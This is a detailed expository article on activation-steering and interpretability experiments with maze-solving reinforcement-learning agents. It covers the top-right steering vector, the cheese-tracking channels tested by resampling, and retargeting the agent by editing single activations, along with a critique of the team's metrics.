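The exceptions are at the small end. Network 1 passes the test only vacuously, because it never goes out of its way for cheese, so the edit has no cheese-seeking to remove. Network 2 is ambiguous, because it only rarely moves towards cheese. Turner illustrated most of the other networks with seed 0, but network 2 doesn't move towards the cheese in that maze, so Turner showed seed 16 instead. There, the edit turns the agent away from the cheese at the relevant square. Turner judged that the method works on the remaining twelve networks, well above the forecast of seven.

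These twelve networks don't all respond equally well. The edit works cleanly in network 7, where the arrows that had led to the cheese now point away from it. In network 14, the mouse heads for the cheese from all the way across the maze without the edit, and avoids it only weakly with the edit. Turner suggested that a smaller coefficient might suit this network better.

Subtracting the cheese vector affects networks 5 and 6 similarly, but adding it in seed 0 increases cheese-seeking in network 6 and not in network 5. Under the blinding hypothesis, this could mean that network 6 responds to a stronger cheese signal, while network 5's response has already reached its limit. Since this comparison uses only one maze, the difference could as easily be specific to that maze.

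Repeating the test on other networks makes it unlikely that the team happened to load an unusual one. The repeat is a weaker check than the hundred-maze measurement, because Turner judged success by looking at vector fields and reported no median probabilities for the other networks. The fifteen networks also share an architecture, a training method and a game.

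## Adding the top-right vector to draw the agent to the corner

If subtracting one forward pass from another is a general way to steer this agent, vectors other than the cheese vector should also work. A teammate raised this objection with Turner a few weeks before the team published its second vector on 31 March 2023. The objection had some force because Turner had tried to find other vectors in January and failed. Mini and colleagues recorded that, after these failures, Turner lowered the estimated chance that such edits would work on agents trained on Atari games from 50% to 30% on 4 March. Turner raised it to 80% five days later, after new results.

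Turner decided that failing to find a second vector within a day would be a bad sign. After five minutes of thought, Turner tried a first idea, giving it a 30% chance of working, and it worked. But the earlier failures suggest that many differences between two mazes don't steer the agent.

### A maze with an open corner

The idea came from Grietzer's observation that the agent heads for the top-right more readily when the farthest square it can reach in that direction is closer to the corner.

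Turner built a pair of mazes around this. One is an ordinary maze, and the other is the same maze with a corridor opened through the walls, so that the mouse can reach the extreme top-right corner. In both, the mouse stands on its starting square and the cheese stays in the same place. Write *m* for the ordinary layout and *m*⁺ for the opened one. The top-right vector is

*t* = *A*(*m*⁺, *c*, *s*) − *A*(*m*, *c*, *s*),

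computed at the same middle layer as the cheese vector. Later forward passes add β*t* to the activations there, where β is the coefficient.

Mini and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign in their main text, but the definition above follows their appendix, which agrees with Turner's original post. The main-text formula also removes the cheese from the opened maze, while Turner left it in both mazes. This is probably a notation error, but if the experiments had used such a pair, adding the difference would also have subtracted a cheese vector, and some of the pull towards the corner would have come from hiding the cheese.

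Turner reports that a free square in the corner doesn't produce a working vector unless it is connected to the rest of the maze, so the vector must encode more than the presence of an open square there. It probably can't encode the whole route from the mouse to the corner, because each middle-layer activation has a receptive field large enough to cover a corridor leading into the corner but not a path across a large maze.

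When the mouse is on the starting square, adding the vector once makes the activations exactly those of the opened maze, by the vector's definition. Grietzer had already seen how the agent behaves in that maze. On other squares, adding the vector should still be much like showing the agent the opened maze until the mouse comes near the altered squares, for the same reason as with the cheese vector. In a large maze, the similarity should therefore last for most of the way through.

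### The effect in the same maze

Mini and colleagues added the vector in 100 mazes and measured the policy at the decision squares, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. The mouse became more likely to step towards the corner, and they call the effect strong. This measurement doesn't show whether the mouse then reaches the corner, which is visible only in the vector fields of individual mazes.

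In seed 0, the unedited agent's arrows lead to a dead end on the right-hand side of the maze, well below the top-right 5×5 squares. With the vector added once, the agent goes to the corner, and most of the changed arrows are in the upper-right quarter of the maze. In seed 22, the vector also redirects the agent from a dead end towards the corner, and in seed 2 it makes the agent much more likely to reach the corner.

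The vector has no effect in seed 1. Turner found that it usually has less effect in small mazes, though not always, and did not know why. Part of the reason may be that small mazes give the mouse few choices of direction for the vector to change. Seed 1 is a 3×3 maze with only four cells, one in each corner, joined by three openings, so the mouse faces at most one real choice of direction.

### Changing the coefficient

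Turner also added the vector in seed 0 at five different strengths.

| Coefficient β | Effect in seed 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor changes |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | In the right-most column, the mouse goes up to the corner instead of down |
| 10 | Little change on most squares, but the mouse is more likely to go up in the right-most column |
| 20 | On every square, moves down or left become much more likely |

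Turner concluded that the attraction is easy to adjust, with a coefficient of 0.5 increasing it a little and 1 or 2 increasing it a lot. The results in seed 0 support this only at the low end. Going from 0.5 to 1 makes a clear difference, but going up to 5 or 10 adds little. As with the cheese vector, tuning the coefficient brought no appreciable benefit. The seed 0 results are also descriptions of pictures of one maze, so they can't establish how the response changes with the coefficient in general.

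At a strength of 20, the policy breaks down. Turner calls the result garbage, though the mouse does tend to move away from the corner that the vector normally draws it to. Because the effect reverses, the vector does not simply control how strongly the mouse seeks the corner. The edit has probably pushed the activations so far outside their usual range that training never shaped how the later layers respond to them.

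Perhaps more surprisingly, the agent still behaves sensibly when the top-right vector is multiplied by 10. This may be because the vector is zero wherever an activation's window contains none of the altered squares, so even a tenfold edit leaves the network's information about the rest of the maze intact. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a fairly direct check would be to add noise only where the vector is nonzero, at ten times the vector's size.

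### Using the vector in other mazes

The cheese vector worked in another maze only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. One might expect the top-right vector to transfer more widely, because the corner is in the same place in every maze of a given size. Turner computed it in seed 0 and added it in seed 2, where the agent went to the top-right corner and ignored the cheese. In seed 28, the same vector didn't quite bring the agent to the corner, and its effect looked more like "go up and then right".

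Turner wondered why the vector isn't specific to one maze, since a network might well mix information about the corner with information about the walls. The team's method avoids much of this problem because subtracting one forward pass from the other cancels whatever the two mazes share, and the convolutions keep the remaining difference near the altered squares. Walls near the corridor can still affect the vector, so it may fit some mazes better than others.

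When Turner took the vector from the small maze with seed 1 and added it in the larger maze with seed 60, the agent navigated competently to the middle of the maze. This may be because small mazes are padded with walls on all sides, which puts their top-right corner near the centre of the image. If the vector marks a place in the image, it should draw the agent to the centre of a maze that fills the grid, as it did in seed 60.

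On this account, the top-right vector depends on location much as the cheese vector does, and "top-right" describes where the corridor was. Opening a corridor to another part of a maze would test this, although the agent may respond to open corridors only in the region where training placed the cheese.

The top-right vector from seed 1 has no effect in seed 1's small maze but changes the agent's route in seed 60. The vector is therefore not too weak to steer the agent, and its lack of effect in seed 1 must have something to do with that maze.

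### Combining the two vectors

The team then applied both edits at once, replacing the middle-layer activations with

*A* + α*v* + β*t*, with α = −1 and β = +1,

where *v* is the cheese vector. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner, as it did under the two edits separately. Mini and colleagues had thought the vectors might interfere destructively and were surprised that they did not. Their evidence is a set of vector fields, and the heading in their appendix claims only that the vectors "sometimes" do not interfere.

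Turner describes the effects as roughly additive. To make this precise, let *F*(α, β) be the change in the network's outputs, before it converts them to probabilities, when the edit uses these two coefficients. The effects are additive if

*F*(α, β) = *F*(α, 0) + *F*(0, β).

The probabilities can't add up in this way because subtracting the cheese vector alone usually brings the probability of stepping towards the cheese close to zero, and a second edit can barely lower it further. The two edits also push in the same direction at the decision square, since turning away from the cheese usually means heading for the corner. The joint edit is more informative past the decision square, in mazes like seed 0, where an agent that ignores the cheese may still stop short of the corner.

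The additive effects of the two vectors are weak evidence that the network has separate parts for seeking cheese and seeking the corner, which the vectors adjust independently. The network's only nonlinear steps before the final probabilities are setting negative numbers to zero and keeping the largest value in each pooling neighbourhood. As long as edits don't change which numbers become zero or which values the pooling keeps, the outputs respond exactly linearly and the effects of any two edits add up. This would be true of small edits even if a single mechanism handled both the cheese and the corner. The team's edits are large enough to reverse the agent's choices, so additivity was not guaranteed, but it requires only that the two edits interact weakly over the range the team tried.

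When the cheese is far from the corner, the two vectors are nonzero at different positions in the middle layer, so their effects can interact only in later layers, even if the vectors use the same channels. Repeating the joint edit with the cheese close to the opened corridor would be a harder test, because the vectors would then overlap.

Turner was also interested in composition because the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the number of vectors. If *n* vectors combine without interfering with each other, including or leaving out each one gives 2<sup>*n*</sup> configurations, and allowing strong and weak addition and subtraction gives 5<sup>*n*</sup>. The two vectors here would then give 25, but each reliably works in only one direction in network 5, so in practice the team had closer to four.

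### Why subtracting the vector does so little

Adding the top-right vector makes the agent seek the corner more, but subtracting it doesn't make the agent seek the corner less. Mini and colleagues found this at the decision squares of their 100 mazes, and Turner saw almost no change in the vector fields of seeds 0 and 2 when he subtracted the vector. Subtracting the cheese vector does work, but adding it does almost nothing. Turner had no explanation for either failure.

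The missing effect may partly be due to the low probability of stepping towards the corner before the edit. The unedited policy's median probability of stepping towards the cheese is 0.81, so in half the mazes its probability of stepping towards the corner is at most 0.19 and couldn't fall far. Seed 0 is also a poor test of reduced corner-seeking, because the unedited agent doesn't reach the corner there. But in the other half of the mazes, the probability could have fallen further.

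The appendix suggests that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top-right corner, and that adding the vector increases this priority. If so, subtracting the vector should lower it, so the asymmetry between adding and subtracting is evidence against the simplest form of this idea.

A reader of Turner's post proposed an explanation closer to Grietzer's account of the cheese vector. On this view, adding the top-right vector creates the appearance of a path where none exists, but subtracting it from an ordinary maze fails because there is no path to remove. Another reader replied that the vector might instead act on a tendency to go to the top-right, which the network computes from the path. Subtraction should weaken that tendency whether or not the path exists, so its failure is evidence for the first reader's view, at least at this layer. The second reader expected the difference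 between adding and subtracting to shrink or disappear at a later layer, where the network is more likely to have turned the path into a tendency.

The definition of the vector supports the first view in one respect. If the mouse is on the starting square of the opened maze, subtracting *t* gives exactly the activations of the ordinary maze, where the agent is less drawn to the corner, so subtraction must work there. Similarly, adding the cheese vector on the starting square of a maze without cheese must make the agent behave as if the cheese were present. The team's two successful edits change the activations, at least on the starting square, into those of a real maze. The two failed edits push the activations in the opposite direction, by adding the effect of cheese to a maze that already has it or subtracting the effect of a corridor from a maze that has none.

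This still doesn't explain why such activations have no effect on the later layers. One conjecture is that the steps that set negative numbers to zero remove them. Suppose an activation that responds to an open corridor is −0.2 in an ordinary maze. Adding the vector raises it by 1 to 0.8, which passes through. Subtracting the vector lowers it by 1 to −1.2, which becomes zero, just as −0.2 would have. This can't be the full explanation, because the next residual block adds its result to its original input, so negative values can bypass that step and reach the third IMPALA block. The example also doesn't cover the cheese vector, where the network would have to stop responding to a signal that is already positive.

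The asymmetry isn't built into the architecture either, since network 6 responded in seed 0 when Turner added the cheese vector. One reader suggested varying the coefficient in small steps around zero and recording how the next few layers respond. If the response flattens on one side of zero within a layer or two, the asymmetry probably arises near the edited layer. If those layers respond equally in both directions, it must arise closer to the output.

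## Eleven channels that track where the cheese is

The cheese vector can change thousands of middle-layer activations at once, so its success doesn't show which ones the agent uses to find cheese. Ulisse Mini had built a graphical maze editor, and Turner had built a display of the network's activations that updated with every change to the maze. Grietzer used these tools to look through the channels the cheese vector affected, and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere.

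Grietzer then set the whole channel to zero and compared vector fields in dozens of mazes. The agent became slightly but reliably less likely to seek cheese, and Mini and colleagues report no other effect on its behaviour. Turner and Grietzer later inspected all 128 channels by eye and found ten more that track the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

### What the channels look like

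Channel 55 normally has values of about 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere. When someone moves the cheese left in the editor, the patch of positive values moves left with it. The other ten channels track the cheese in the same way.

The network's ability to detect cheese is unsurprising, since nothing else in the maze has its colour. It was harder to predict that single channels would show the cheese's position so plainly, because a network can also spread information over many channels so that none shows it alone. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found information spread this way in one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They saw no channel in the first convolutional layer that responded specifically to cheese. But when they grouped positions with similar values across all 64 channels, they could pick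 out the ones that belonged to the cheese, with some sorting by hand.

They also saw no channel in a convolutional layer of the second IMPALA block that responded only to cheese. If their network resembles network 5, the clear signal in channel 55 may first form in the residual block that ends at the middle layer. But they judged the channels by eye and could have missed a fainter signal.

Turner and Grietzer chose the eleven channels without a numerical threshold. They also looked at channels one at a time, so they would have missed any information that exists only in a combination of channels.

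### Testing the channels by resampling

A channel may follow the cheese even if the later layers ignore it, or use it for something else as well. The team's hypothesis was that the eleven channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's position in the image. To state this exactly, write *C*(*x*) for the activations of the eleven channels on an image *x*, *R*(*x*) for those of the other 117, and *g* for the rest of the network, which turns both into action probabilities. If the hypothesis is true, then

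*g*(*C*(*x*′), *R*(*x*)) = *g*(*C*(*x*), *R*(*x*))

for every image *x*′ with the cheese in the same position as in *x*, however different its walls. The other 117 channels may depend on anything in the image, including the cheese.

The test comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which proposes a general way to check explanations of neural networks. An explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so a researcher swaps them and sees whether the network still behaves the same. For the maze agent, the procedure was:

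1. Run the network on a maze with the mouse on each free square in turn, and record the action probabilities.
2. Generate a second maze with random walls but the cheese in the same position, run the network on it, and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on the first maze again, but overwrite the eleven channels at the middle layer with the stored values before the later layers run.
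4. Compare the new action probabilities with the original ones.
5. Repeat with a second maze that has its cheese at random, usually somewhere else.

The stored values stay the same while the mouse moves around the first maze, so the swap removes any information the channels contain about the mouse's position or the walls.

Redwood Research argues that setting the channels to zero, though simpler, tests the wrong claim. Later layers may depend on a component's activations staying in their usual range, even if those activations carry no relevant information about the current input. Replacing them with values from another input keeps that range and removes only the connection to the current input. In channel 55, the usual background is −0.2, so zeroing the channel erases the cheese signal and also raises the activations around it.

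The original post describes taking all eleven channels from one source maze, but the paper's appendix describes generating new source mazes for each channel. Under the second procedure, step 5 would give the later layers up to eleven conflicting cheese positions. That would test whether a scrambled signal matters, but not whether a consistent signal moves the agent. The two accounts report identical results, so one of the descriptions is probably imprecise.

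### Results at the decision square

In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues checked whether resampling the channels' activations from another maze changed the most probable action at the decision square. The action changed in 40% of cases when the source maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the cheese's position accounts for most of the channels' effect on the agent's choice at this square.

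The strict hypothesis predicts 0% when the cheese is in the same place, and the team concludes that the channels also weakly affect behaviour in other ways. Some of the 11% may reflect very small changes, because a slight shift can change the most probable action when two actions are nearly tied.

The vector fields suggest part of the reason the figure is only 40%, which may seem low for channels that are supposed to give the later layers the cheese's location. When the source maze had its cheese near the top-right, the agent went to that place in its own maze as if the cheese were there. When the source maze had its cheese in the bottom-right, the agent usually went to the top-right instead, much as it often ignores real cheese far from the corner. An agent already heading for the top-right corner would then be expected to keep going there. In other mazes, the old and new cheese positions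 may lie down the same path, which would also leave the agent's choice unchanged.

The 40% also includes every change of action, whether or not it takes the agent towards the new position. A stricter test would check whether the resampled agent makes the same choice as an unedited agent that sees real cheese at the new position. The team's vector fields allow this comparison informally, but the 40% figure does not measure it. Research on causal abstraction uses tests like this, in which an explanation has to predict what the network will do after a swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of causal abstraction in *Causal Abstraction*.

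### Results over whole mazes

The team also measured the effect of resampling on every free square in the first 30 mazes. The measure was the total variation distance, which for action probabilities *p* before the swap and *q* after it is

½ Σ<sub>*a*</sub> |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|.

It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two policies never choose the same action. The table gives averages over squares and mazes, along with the team's figures for two single channels.

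| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese at random |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone, chosen at random | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The position of the cheese makes a difference of 0.38 points for the eleven cheese-tracking channels. It makes no meaningful difference for the random channels, where the gap is 0.06 points and has the wrong sign, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

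Turner still found these results weaker than expected. If the hypothesis were exactly right, the first figure in the table would be zero, but it is higher than the figure for the random channels, about which the team had made no claim.

Mini and colleagues suggest a selection effect. They had probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions, so any disturbance to them, including new walls, would have a larger effect. Channel 52, which they chose at random for comparison, had much less influence than channel 55 in both conditions. This compares only two channels, but the explanation is plausible.

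Selection could explain why 0.88% is higher than 0.60%, but not why it is so close to 1.26%, since a more influential set of channels would raise both the 0.88% and the 1.26%. By this measure, replacing the channels while keeping the cheese's position has 70% of the effect of replacing them without keeping it.

A reader of the team's first post pointed out a problem with the measure that may account for this. Averaging over squares gives every square equal weight, so many small changes on unimportant squares can outweigh a large change on an important one. A 17×17 maze has 161 free squares, so an edit that completely reversed the agent's choice at the decision square and changed nothing else would give an average change of 1/161, or about 0.6%. A negligible shift of 0.6% on every square would give the same average. In the maze with seed 0, resampling from a maze with its cheese elsewhere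 made the agent ignore the cheese and head for the top-right, yet the average change was only 1.3%.

The reader suggested comparing where the mouse ends up. Since the agent has no memory, its movements form a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for its next square depend only on its current square. If *P* is the matrix of these probabilities and the row vector *p*<sub>0</sub> represents the mouse's starting position, then *p*<sub>0</sub>*P*<sup>*t*</sup> gives the probability of the mouse being on each square after *t* steps. Comparing these probabilities with and without resampling would give more weight to squares that affect the mouse's route. The reader proposed using the distribution that the chain eventually settles into. But if reaching the cheese ends the run, an agent with even a small chance of finding it will eventually get there, so a fixed number of steps would probably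 be more informative.

How strongly the results support the hypothesis depends heavily on the measure. At the decision square, keeping the cheese's position removes 29 of the 40 percentage points, or nearly three quarters of the effect. Over whole mazes, it removes 0.38 of 1.26 points, or about 30%. The decision square is the better measure because the agent's choice there determines whether it goes for the cheese, but neither measure has an agreed passing threshold. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing later admitted being confused about what the method's scores mean, even for Redwood Research's own examples.

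The method also can't separate features that always occur together. Cheese always lies on open floor, so every source maze with cheese in the same place has open floor there too. The channels could carry information about both, and the method would not detect it.

### Which values carry the signal

The positive values in channel 55 track the cheese's location. The negative values show no obvious pattern, and the team suspected that they were irrelevant. The next residual block sets the negative values to zero before its convolutions, but they can still bypass that step and reach the third IMPALA block.

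To test whether the agent needs the detailed pattern of negative values in channel 55, the team replaced the whole channel with −0.2, except for one large positive value at a chosen position. This drew the agent to that position about as well as changing the single value and leaving the rest alone, so the agent doesn't need the detailed pattern to respond to the positive value. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the positive values there. It may still matter that the other values are negative, since the replacement kept them at their usual level. The team also tried setting them all to zero, which would help to settle the question, but did not describe the result.

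The resampling results also suggest that the negative values matter little. The cheese can influence only part of each channel. The other values depend on the rest of the maze, and resampling replaces them with values from a maze with different walls. If the later layers relied on those values, the agent's choices at the decision square should often change even when the cheese stays in place, but they seldom do. The average change is 0.88%, so those values could still have a small influence.

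Zeroing channel 55 has only a subtle effect. If the channel helps the agent locate the cheese, the effect is most likely small because the other ten channels still show where the cheese is. By the whole-maze measure, resampling channel 55 alone has about a quarter of the effect of resampling all eleven, so at least by that measure it isn't unusually weak for the group.

### Is this a circuit?

Mini and colleagues write in their paper that they identified circuits for the goal of reaching the cheese. In their earlier post, they more cautiously describe the channels as inputs to such circuits.

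In interpretability research, a circuit usually means a set of components and connections between them that is sufficient for a particular computation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns this definition into testable criteria: how much of the network's behaviour the circuit preserves, how localized that behaviour is, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary.

The eleven channels are all in a single layer. The team did not trace how earlier layers compute them from the image, or how later layers combine them with the walls and the mouse's position to choose a move. They acknowledged that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the channels. Trim and Grayston also had trouble with the middle layer, where the automatic grouping that had worked well in the first layer put most positions in one large group and each of the others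 in its own group. Later work started with channels near the output that signal a direction.

The eleven channels may not contain all the information about the cheese at the middle layer. Moving the real cheese redirects the agent more effectively than setting values in all eleven channels by hand, and the team infers that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms it did not find. This is likely, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The team set only one value in each channel, whereas real cheese produces a patch of natural values, so the edit may have been a poor imitation.

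Resampling could answer the question more directly. Researchers could run the network on the same maze with and without cheese, then combine the eleven channels from the first run with the other 117 from the second. If the agent still sought the cheese as usual, the eleven channels would be sufficient to guide it there. The reverse combination would show whether the other 117 can guide the agent to the cheese without the eleven. Mini and colleagues report neither test.

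### Redundant or distributed?

The paper also calls the network's representation of the goal "redundant" and "distributed". It is distributed because several channels carry the cheese's position. Redundancy usually means something stronger, that the network can lose one copy of the information and still work using the others. The small effect of zeroing channel 55 fits this. But Mini and colleagues steered the agent better by editing some of the eleven channels than by editing channel 55 alone, and better still by editing all eleven. If the channels were interchangeable copies, editing more of them might not have helped.

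The channels also seem to have different functions. Setting a value in channel 88 affects the agent much as it does in channel 55, but in channel 42 the effect is limited to certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each activation contributes to an output, and found evidence that the later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently. A team member suggested in reply to a reader that each channel feeds a slightly different computation, which encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. This could help explain why the agent's tendency to seek cheese depends on several distances, but the team did not establish which conditions apply to which channel.

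Resampling each channel alone and then all eleven together would help measure how redundant the channels are. If they can substitute for one another, the joint effect should be larger than the sum of the separate effects. The team gives a separate figure only for channel 55.

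## Sending the agent to a chosen square by setting one activation

If the later layers treat a high value in channel 55 as marking the cheese's location, raising a value elsewhere in that channel should send the mouse there. Turner suspected this after the team found the channel, and was so eager to test it that no forecast was recorded first. The edit often worked, though it changes only one activation. Mini and colleagues use the term "retargeting" for making the agent head to a chosen place by editing its activations, without retraining.

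### How the edit works

1. Choose a target square and find its column and row on the 25×25 game grid, counting any walls that pad a smaller maze.
2. Multiply both numbers by 16/25, or 0.64, and round them to get the matching position in the 16×16 channel.
3. Run the network as far as the middle layer and set the activation at that position in channel 55 to +5.5.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and draw the mouse's move from the resulting probabilities.
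5. Repeat the edit at the same position on every later step, wherever the mouse is.

For example, a target in column 19 and row 10 gives 12.16 and 6.4, so the edit goes at position (12, 6). Since one activation covers more than one maze square, neighbouring squares often get the same edit. The method can therefore direct the agent to a small region of the maze, but not always to a single square.

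The value of 5.5 is about nine times the 0.6 that real cheese produces there. The team tried a range of values and tuned the choice by hand on the maze with seed 0, where larger values worked better. The edit may need to be this large because the one edited channel has to outweigh the other ten cheese-tracking channels, which still mark the real cheese.

The edited agent still finds its way through the maze, even though one channel marks cheese on the left and another marks it on the right. Turner pointed out that this conflict could have badly damaged the mouse's ability to navigate if the network used the cheese's position to work out where the top-right corner is. Mini and colleagues show three examples in which the mouse ignores the real cheese and goes to the target, and a fourth in which the edit fails to bring it there.

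Zeroing channel 55 weakened cheese-seeking only slightly, and to send the mouse somewhere new the team had to put a high value in a new position. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a write-up of later work, instead describes the cheese-tracking channels as ones that researchers could ablate, or zero out, to retarget the agent.

### Normalized path probability

To compare edits across whole mazes, the team needed a score that works for both near and distant squares. The plain probability of walking straight to a square shrinks with every extra step, which would make distant squares look almost unreachable even for an agent that heads for them steadily. Mini and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the step probabilities, which they call the normalized path probability. For a target *s*<sub>*t*</sub> that lies *t* steps from the starting square *s*<sub>0</sub>,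 it is

*P*<sub>path</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> | π) = [π(*a*<sub>0</sub> | *s*<sub>0</sub>) × π(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>) × … × π(*a*<sub>*t*−1</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)]<sup>1/*t*</sup>.

Here π is the policy; *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub> and so on are the squares along the unique shortest path to the target; and each *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the move from one square to the next. If the target is the starting square, the score is the probability of staying put.

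Suppose a target is three steps away and the policy takes the right steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The product is 0.36, and the score is its cube root, about 0.71. A policy that took the right step with probability 0.71 every time would get the same score on a path of any length. An agent that chose evenly among the five moves would score 0.2 for every square, so 0.2 is a rough guide to what counts as a low score.

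### One channel compared with eleven

The team measured retargeting in the mazes with seeds 0 to 99. They removed the cheese to reduce the variance, made each free square the target in turn, and computed the score for that square under the edit. A 13×13 maze has 97 free squares, so it takes 97 edits. Colouring each square by its score gives a heatmap of how easy it is to send the agent there.

Mini and colleagues compare heatmaps for four cases: the unedited agent, the agent with channel 55 edited, the agent with the matching activation in all eleven cheese-tracking channels set to +1.0, and the unedited agent with real cheese on the target square. In 13×13 mazes, the score averaged over all free squares was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for all eleven channels. They give no averages for the other two cases, but the heatmap colours show that scores were lowest overall for the unedited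 agent and highest with real cheese on the target square.

The unedited agent already scores well on many squares, because the score measures only whether the agent tends to walk along the path to a square, not whether it would stop there. An agent on its way to the top-right corner gets high scores for all the squares it passes. Part of the 0.647 therefore comes from where the agent was going anyway. The published averages don't show how large that part is, so it would be useful to have the average for the unedited agent.

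The two averages are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If the mouse takes each step correctly with probability 0.647, its chance of walking a 20-step path without deviating is 0.647<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.0002. With 0.695, the chance is about 0.0007. The small gain per step from editing all eleven channels would therefore make a perfect 20-step walk about four times as likely.

But the mouse can pause or backtrack and still arrive. Imagine a corridor 20 steps long in which the mouse moves forward with probability 0.647 at each time step. The chance that it moves forward every time is only 0.0002. If it stands still the rest of the time, it reaches the end after about 31 time steps on average, well within the game's limit of 500. If it steps back instead, it needs fewer than 70 on average.

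The score can also make an edit look better than it is, because one step has little influence on the average over a long path. Suppose the mouse takes the right step with probability 0.95 at 19 of the 20 squares, but with probability only 0.01 at the remaining one, a fork. The score is (0.95<sup>19</sup> × 0.01)<sup>1/20</sup>, or about 0.76. This is higher than both of the team's averages, yet the mouse will nearly always take the wrong branch. Simulating many runs and counting how often the edited mouse reaches its target within the time limit would be more informative, but the team does not report such a count.

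Both edits use the same mazes and the same score, so comparing them is more reliable than interpreting either average on its own. But only about eight of the hundred mazes are 13×13, if the twelve possible sizes are about equally common. The team's plot of average score against maze size is more convincing because it doesn't depend on one size. The plot also includes a third edit, which sets the activation to +2.3 in the seven channels the team calls "effective" (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113). Editing all eleven channels works best, followed by the seven, and then channel 55 alone.

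Mini and colleagues conclude that editing more of the network's cheese-seeking circuitry helps, and that a larger value in a single channel doesn't make up for leaving the others alone. The total size of the edit doesn't explain the result either, since the eleven-channel edit does better with a smaller total (11 × 1.0 = 11) than the seven-channel edit (7 × 2.3 = 16.1).

Part of the explanation may instead be that the later layers respond better to the eleven-channel edit because its values are more like those they received in training. Its value of 1.0 is much closer than 2.3 or 5.5 to the 0.6 that real cheese produces in channel 55. The team tuned the size of the edit separately for one channel and for eleven, so the number of channels and the size of the values both changed. Trying several sizes for each number of channels, and publishing all the scores, would help separate the two explanations.

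### Why real cheese works better

Real cheese attracts the agent more strongly than an edited activation does, so Mini and colleagues think they missed some of the network's cheese-seeking mechanisms. If the cheese's position reached the later layers only through the eleven channels, marking a position in those channels should work about as well as putting cheese there.

The later layers receive only the middle layer's output, so whatever real cheese adds beyond the edits must be in the other 117 channels of that layer or in details of the eleven channels that the edits fail to copy. Only the first case would mean that the team had overlooked some of the channels that carry the cheese's position.

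The second possibility is a serious one because the edit sets one activation to the same value in every channel, while a natural patch of activations may differ in strength and shape between channels. A patch can also mark a location more precisely than a single activation can. If the cheese moves by one square, the values around it shift slightly, but the edit may not change. Real cheese might therefore attract the agent more strongly than the edit does, even if the eleven channels carry all the relevant information.

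The results with real cheese are also a sensible standard for judging the edits. The unedited agent often passes by real cheese, so an edit that imitated cheese perfectly would still fail in many mazes. Mini and colleagues similarly note that the retargeted agent sometimes ignores the edited location, just as the original agent sometimes ignores the cheese.

### Where retargeting fails

The edits work worst for targets far from the top-right path, which runs from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner. The team measured each square's distance in steps from the nearest point on this path, then averaged the scores at each distance under the seven-channel edit. The average was about 0.9 for squares on the path, fell below 0.3 by a distance of 25 steps, and levelled off at around 0.2, which is what an agent moving at random would score. The averages for distant squares are less certain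 because only large mazes contain them.

These numbers alone can't show how much the edit does, since the unedited agent also seldom goes far from the top-right path. To control for this, the team divided the score of each square under the edit by its score without the edit:

ratio = *P*<sub>path</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> | π<sub>edited</sub>) / *P*<sub>path</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> | π).

A ratio above 1 means the edit raised the score. If a square on the top-right path goes from 0.80 to 0.88, its ratio is 1.1. If a square at the end of a side branch goes from 0.10 to 0.20, its ratio is 2, even though the mouse is still unlikely to go there. The average ratio reached about 5 for targets fairly near the path, then declined with distance but stayed above 1. Since no score can be higher than 1, a ratio of 5 is possible only for a square that scored 0.2 or less without the edit, so the largest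 relative gains must come from squares the agent would otherwise rarely visit.

Mini and colleagues conclude that retargeting raises the probability of reaching a square at any distance from the path. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't mean that every square benefits. Averaging ratios also tends to make results look favourable. If an edit doubles one square's score and halves another's, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the edit has no consistent effect. If the team averaged the ratios square by square, an average only slightly above 1 would be weak evidence of a benefit. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would avoid this problem, because doubling and halving would cancel.

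The team repeated the channel 55 edits from their four examples, at the same positions, in fifteen other mazes of the same size. In some of these mazes, the edits changed the probabilities but not the mouse's most probable path. When the target was far from the top-right path, the mouse tended to go to the region where the cheese had been during training, as it often does when it ignores real cheese.

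In measurements on a hundred mazes, the average score fell as the mazes got larger for all three edits. This seems to contradict the team's earlier suggestion that larger mazes might be easier to retarget. When they first published the edit, they showed the eleven-channel version in the first three mazes they generated at random. They made the suggestion because the maze with seed 45,874 responded poorly and the larger maze with seed 72,660 responded better.

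The two observations may be compatible, because a small maze can have a high average score and still respond weakly to the edit. A 3×3 maze has only seven free squares, most of them on or near the top-right path, so the agent can score well there even if the edit does nothing. The maze also covers only about two positions in each direction in a middle-layer channel, so it is hard to mark one square without marking others. Plotting the ratio against maze size would test this explanation, but the team plotted it only against distance from the path.

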